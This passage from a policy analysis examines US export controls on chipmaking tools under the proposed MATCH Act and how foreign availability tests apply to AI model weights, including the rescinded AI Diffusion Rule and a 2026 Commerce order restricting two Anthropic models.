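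Lawmakers have since softened several provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), prepared for an April committee meeting, gave allies more time. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding similar text to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| Provision | Bill as introduced in April | Text offered in June |
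|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Policy on export licenses | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing of tools at listed factories | License required, with a policy of denial | License required |
| Standard for judging Chinese tools | The global market leader's product, at the date of enactment | Products from the United States and allied suppliers, with no fixed date |
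| Tools covered automatically | All tools that already need a license, all immersion lithography machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools | All tools in entries 3B001 and 3B002, plus certain other lithography machines |

The definition of a chokepoint tool resembles a foreign availability test in reverse. In the June text, a tool qualifies if officials determine that no country of concern produces it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" American and allied products. These conditions are close to the quantity and quality criteria in Part 768, but the bill excludes supply from allies because its purpose is to eliminate that supply. It also omits the comparison with military needs. A Chinese toolmaker that could equip a few military suppliers but not the country's large commercial factories might therefore satisfy Part 768 but not meet the "high volume" standard.

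The June text sets no fixed date for the comparison and requires a new review each year for five years, so a tool could lose its chokepoint status if Chinese manufacturers caught up. But the text covers everything in 3B001 and 3B002 "at a minimum", so the advanced etching tools in 3B001.c would remain covered even if China made excellent equivalents in large numbers.

In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate was set to fold the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose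 approval the sponsors needed. The article puts the deadline for allies at 150 days, but the later House texts set it at 240.

The bill may still be left out of this year's defense package. Senator Ruben Gallego considers it too broad and said Congress might have to postpone it until 2027 if lawmakers could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (December 8, 2026).

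The Dutch government is lobbying hard against the US bill to curb ASML's sales. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

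Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch position. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Even if he is right about enforcement, the bill's sponsors would still object to what European rules permit. A perfectly enforced Dutch rule leaves a gap if it covers fewer machines than the American one.

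### Which tools China makes itself

The MATCH Act as introduced named ten companies in China's toolmaking industry. The table lists some of them by the kind of tool they make.

| Tool | What it does | Chinese makers | Leading foreign makers | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Removes material from the wafer | AMEC, NAURA | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Competitive in many uses |
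| Deposition | Adds thin layers of material | NAURA, Piotech | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Competitive in many uses |
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | SMEE | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Far behind in advanced machines |
| Inspection | Finds defects and measures features | Skyverse | KLA | Behind in advanced tools |

A claim of foreign availability would have to be about a particular tool, not a whole category. AMEC may make an etching tool that works well for one layer of a chip but have nothing suitable for another. Its sales could grow quickly while its customers still depended on Lam Research or Tokyo Electron for the hardest steps. A high Chinese share of the etching market would therefore be weak evidence of foreign availability for the tools now in 3B001.c.

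A factory also needs every kind of tool to produce a chip. Excellent Chinese etching machines cannot replace a missing lithography machine, but they can help a factory get more out of an older one. In a technique called multiple patterning, engineers repeat the printing and etching steps to produce features finer than the lithography machine can print in one pass. Progress in etching can therefore reduce China's dependence on advanced lithography, but the extra steps slow production and lower yield by creating more opportunities for defects.

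The bill's drafters evidently regard lithography as the strongest chokepoint. The first version covered every immersion lithography machine, regardless of precision. These machines print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the wafer. The drafters were less firm about etching. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that an early amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures.

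Servicing matters because Chinese factories already own many foreign machines. Part 768 counts maintainability and service life as part of comparable quality, and an advanced machine needs spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers. The June text covers all of these, including remote help and training. ASML could be the only company able to keep some of its machines running well, so restricting servicing might reduce Chinese output sooner than banning new sales. But it would also give Chinese factories a strong reason to develop their own repair services and to prefer domestic machines for future purchases.

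### Do controls create their own substitutes?

Critics of export controls argue that they speed up the development of foreign substitutes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes this view, as do some writers at the Brookings Institution. A Chinese factory that can buy the best American tool has little reason to risk its production on an unproven domestic one. If the United States blocks sales of the American tool, the domestic supplier gains customers and, perhaps more importantly, experience fixing its product in a working factory.

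The same argument applies to allied suppliers. A November 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, examined how companies in third countries could benefit when Chinese buyers turned away from American tools. A foreign toolmaker that expects the United States to claim jurisdiction over its exports also has a reason to remove American parts from its designs. Dutch members of parliament warned Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

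Another CSIS paper argues that China's drive for self-reliance began before the US export controls. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and in 2015 it published its Made in China 2025 plan, which aimed to replace foreign technology. On this account, Chinese companies would be building substitutes even without the controls, and selling them more American tools would help them produce chips in the meantime.

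The etching case gives this account some support. BIS found comparable Chinese tools more than seven years before the October 2022 controls, so those controls cannot have created them. But the American tools already required a license in 2014, which may have encouraged Chinese factories to buy locally. Stronger evidence is that Chinese toolmakers kept growing after BIS made exports to civilian users easier in 2015, and AMEC listed its shares in Shanghai in 2019. Easier access to American tools may have slowed the effort to replace them, but it evidently did not end that effort.

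AI chips have a similar history. Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China as a whole. The controls gave Huawei customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia. But China also turned away Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips when the United States was willing to allow their sale, so part of the demand for Huawei's chips comes from Chinese policy. Most likely, China had already decided to build substitutes, and US controls made Chinese companies much more willing to buy them.

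The chip controls increase demand for Huawei's processors, but the tool controls limit how many its suppliers can make. If the United States restricted chips but sold China all the tools it wanted, it would protect Huawei's home market while equipping the factories that make its chips. The argument that controls encourage Chinese substitutes is therefore a stronger objection to chip controls alone than to chip and tool controls together. It is also a stronger objection to controls on etching tools, where Chinese companies can respond to new demand fairly quickly, than to controls on lithography tools, where they have much further to go.

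Purchasing records from Chinese factories could help show whether US export controls or Chinese government policy drives the switch to Chinese tools. If controls drive it, purchases of Chinese tools should have risen fastest after October 2022 in the categories that the United States restricted. If Chinese policy drives it, purchases should have risen at a similar rate in categories that American companies could still sell freely. The comparison would have to account for the quality of Chinese tools, because the United States tends to restrict the tools that China finds hardest to make. Slow growth in a restricted category might only mean that no Chinese substitute existed.

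Foreign-owned factories in China offer a cleaner test of whether export controls create demand for substitutes, since their owners have no reason of their own to pursue Chinese self-reliance. In August 2026, Samsung and SK hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, were reportedly considering Chinese tools for their plants in China. If they buy those tools because they fear losing American supplies, that would be good evidence that controls do create such demand. But they might also buy them because of a lower price or pressure from Chinese officials. The June text of the MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned plants from its countrywide controls. If the two companies still switched to Chinese tools with that exemption in place, fear of the controls would be a less convincing explanation.

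## Does the test work for AI model weights?

The test fits model weights poorly because quantity, which matters so much in the dispute over chips, hardly matters for a file. Once a Chinese lab publishes a model, anyone can make unlimited copies, so the dispute is about whether it is as good as the American one.

### Weights under the four criteria

An open-weight model from China easily meets three of the four criteria in Part 768. It comes from a non-US source, and anyone with an internet connection can download it. Copying it costs almost nothing, so one published file could supply any number of foreign militaries.

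The copies are useless without chips to run them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight occupies 8 bits. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading one copy takes eight of them. Eight chips might be enough for a small military team, but a commercial service with millions of users needs thousands, and China is short of chips. An American model would need chips too, so the shortage does not make a Chinese model a worse substitute for an American one.

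Quality is harder to assess. Under Part 768, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must find that the foreign item has the characteristics listed in the Control List entry. When BIS controlled model weights in 2025, it defined them by the amount of computation used to train the model. A Chinese lab with more efficient methods could use far less computation to match an American model. Read literally, the quality criterion would then exclude the Chinese model even if users found the two equally good.

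The President's override is also poorly suited to weights, because it relies on negotiations to end the foreign supply, and no agreement could recall weights that people have already downloaded. The White House's AI framework doesn't restrict Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen either. It leaves out open models and relies on voluntary cooperation with developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

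### An availability test inside the control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built its own availability test into the control on weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights). The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, which would take about 30,000 H100s a little over three months at 40% of their peak speed.

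Exporters needed a license for every destination, with exceptions for some trusted recipients. BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, except those for 18 favored foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. It also used a new foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over closed weights that foreign labs trained on chips subject to US controls.

BIS justified the threshold with a foreign availability argument. It wrote that less powerful models were already stored around the world and "available from foreign sources", so controlling them "would be ineffective". But it controlled the weights above the threshold for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons, which put them outside Part 768.

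Two notes in the entry tied the control to the best published model. Note 1 excluded all published weights. Note 2 excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department could issue opinions on that threshold, and an exporter could classify its own model or ask BIS to do so.

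The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a license under this entry, but would still need a license for one trained with 5 × 10²⁶.

Companies could also train a published model further without losing the exemption, as long as they added no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of *C*, whichever was higher. In this example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

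The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that adversaries who could download the best open model "will have no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one. Part 768 follows similar logic, but the two tests differ in several ways.

| Feature | Part 768 | Entry 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the test | A submission, a committee's certification or the Secretary's decision | The publication of a stronger model |
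| Whose supply counts | Non-US sources | Anyone who publishes weights, including American companies |
| Quantity | Enough to meet China's military needs | No test |
| Quality | The characteristics in the Control List and other relevant attributes | Benchmark results, converted into training operations |
| Result if the test is met | BIS lifts the control unless the President overrides the finding | Weaker closed models fall outside the entry |

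Entry 4E091 therefore tested public availability rather than foreign availability. The test included models published by American companies, so one company could free its rivals' weaker models from control by publishing a stronger one. But it left out closed models, and a Chinese lab could sell an excellent one to any government that wanted it without changing the threshold.

The benchmarks were a further weakness, because an open model might match a closed one on average but be much worse at, say, writing cyberattacks. Note 2 would then have exempted the closed model from controls even though it had the skill that worried officials most. BIS also acknowledged that training computation was only a proxy for performance. A developer with unusually efficient methods could have trained a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and exported it freely.

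### How the control ended

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI.

GAO, Congress's audit office, found in a May 12 legal decision that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). It also found that the blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters of advanced weights to keep checking whether the control applied to them, since the government has five years to bring a case.

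The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the agency had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed entry 4E091. The control had been in the regulations for 22 months, but nobody learned whether its moving threshold would work in practice.

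### The encryption precedent

The United States had already exempted one kind of software from foreign availability review. In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption products from the Munitions List, which covers military goods, to the Commerce Control List. The EAA's foreign availability provisions would normally have applied to products on that list, but his executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, exempted the encryption products. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products when deciding on a license or a control, but did not have to act on what he found.

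Clinton gave two reasons. Encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and the government could not debate foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. That information, which the order did not describe, plausibly included the names of foreign products that American intelligence agencies could break. A foreign program might look as good as an American one but contain a flaw that only those agencies knew about.

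The argument from secrecy is weak for open weights, because anyone can download and test a Chinese model. BIS relied on public benchmarks in 2025. Secrecy would matter more if officials were comparing American models with unpublished Chinese ones, or testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The argument from harm is also weaker for model weights than for encryption. Many people would use encryption only if it came built into popular American software, so exporting that software could make surveillance harder even though determined users had foreign alternatives. But a hostile government that already has a comparable AI model gains little from a second one.

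The order also required officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", whatever its value as information. Weights are also functional, since a computer can run them, but BIS classed them as technology and exempted any that were published. A government that followed the 1996 approach more closely might try to control open weights. That could stop American labs from publishing their models but would not affect models that Chinese labs had already released.

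Foreign competition remained part of the debate despite the Secretary's discretion. The government relaxed most of the encryption controls in 2000, after American software companies complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign rivals.

### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department did this although it was not enforcing entry 4E091. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

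Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately notify a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence and section 4817 of title 50, which allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under section 4817, officials must consider foreign development when they identify such technologies, but the section has no test of quality or quantity like the one in Part 768.

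The June order mainly affected access, since ordinary users never receive the weights. It barred both foreign users and Anthropic's foreign staff. The AI Diffusion Rule had placed no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces, and its license requirement did not cover American companies' foreign employees.

It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. BIS had long held that remote use was not an export if the software stayed on an American server and the user could not download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answers as a release of its technology.

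About two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned on July 1.

In its defense, Anthropic said that the security flaws a tester had found with Fable 5 were minor and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. EFF, a digital rights group, also objected that other models with similar hacking abilities remained uncontrolled. These are good reasons to question a control on one company, but a foreign availability assessment would not count GPT-5.5 because its supplier is American.

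Security experts and executives did cite foreign supply as a reason to lift the controls, in an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they considered Chinese open-weight models "just months behind" the best American ones and thought the Chinese government probably had stronger, unreleased models.

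But they also complained that the order deprived defenders of the best available tools. If Chinese models had been comparable, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. The letter is better evidence that the control hurt defenders than that foreign substitutes had made it useless.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

The letter's estimate of "months" is a judgment by people who wanted the control lifted, and it could mean three months or eleven. Still, critics and supporters of controls can both accept that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by less than a year, though they disagree about what this implies.

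Critics infer that controls on weights are pointless, because an adversary need only wait a few months for an open model that can do the same work. They also argue that the controls drive customers away from American companies. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. This argument is strongest for ordinary commercial uses, because a bank in Brazil, for example, can use a model that is good enough for its work even if better ones exist.

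Supporters reply that controls are meant to cause delay. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted advanced AI to spread in stages, so that developers could study the risks of each generation and prepare safeguards before it reached everyone. The bureau set chip allowances for many foreign data centers at a level about 12 months behind what it expected the leading models to need. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a delay of even a few months could matter a great deal, provided that defenders can use the model to repair those flaws first.

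The moving threshold in entry 4E091 offered a compromise between these views. If open models were six months behind, BIS would control a new American model for roughly six months, until open models caught up. The control's value would depend on what the United States could do in that time. It would cover almost nothing if there were no gap.

A control on weights would do little to preserve the lead. BIS believed that the leading companies already kept their best weights private, so the license requirement mainly affected where they could store them abroad and how securely. Anyone stealing the weights would ignore the requirement. Chinese labs can also narrow the gap without the weights through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. This requires only ordinary access to the other model, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other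 foreign labs of doing it.
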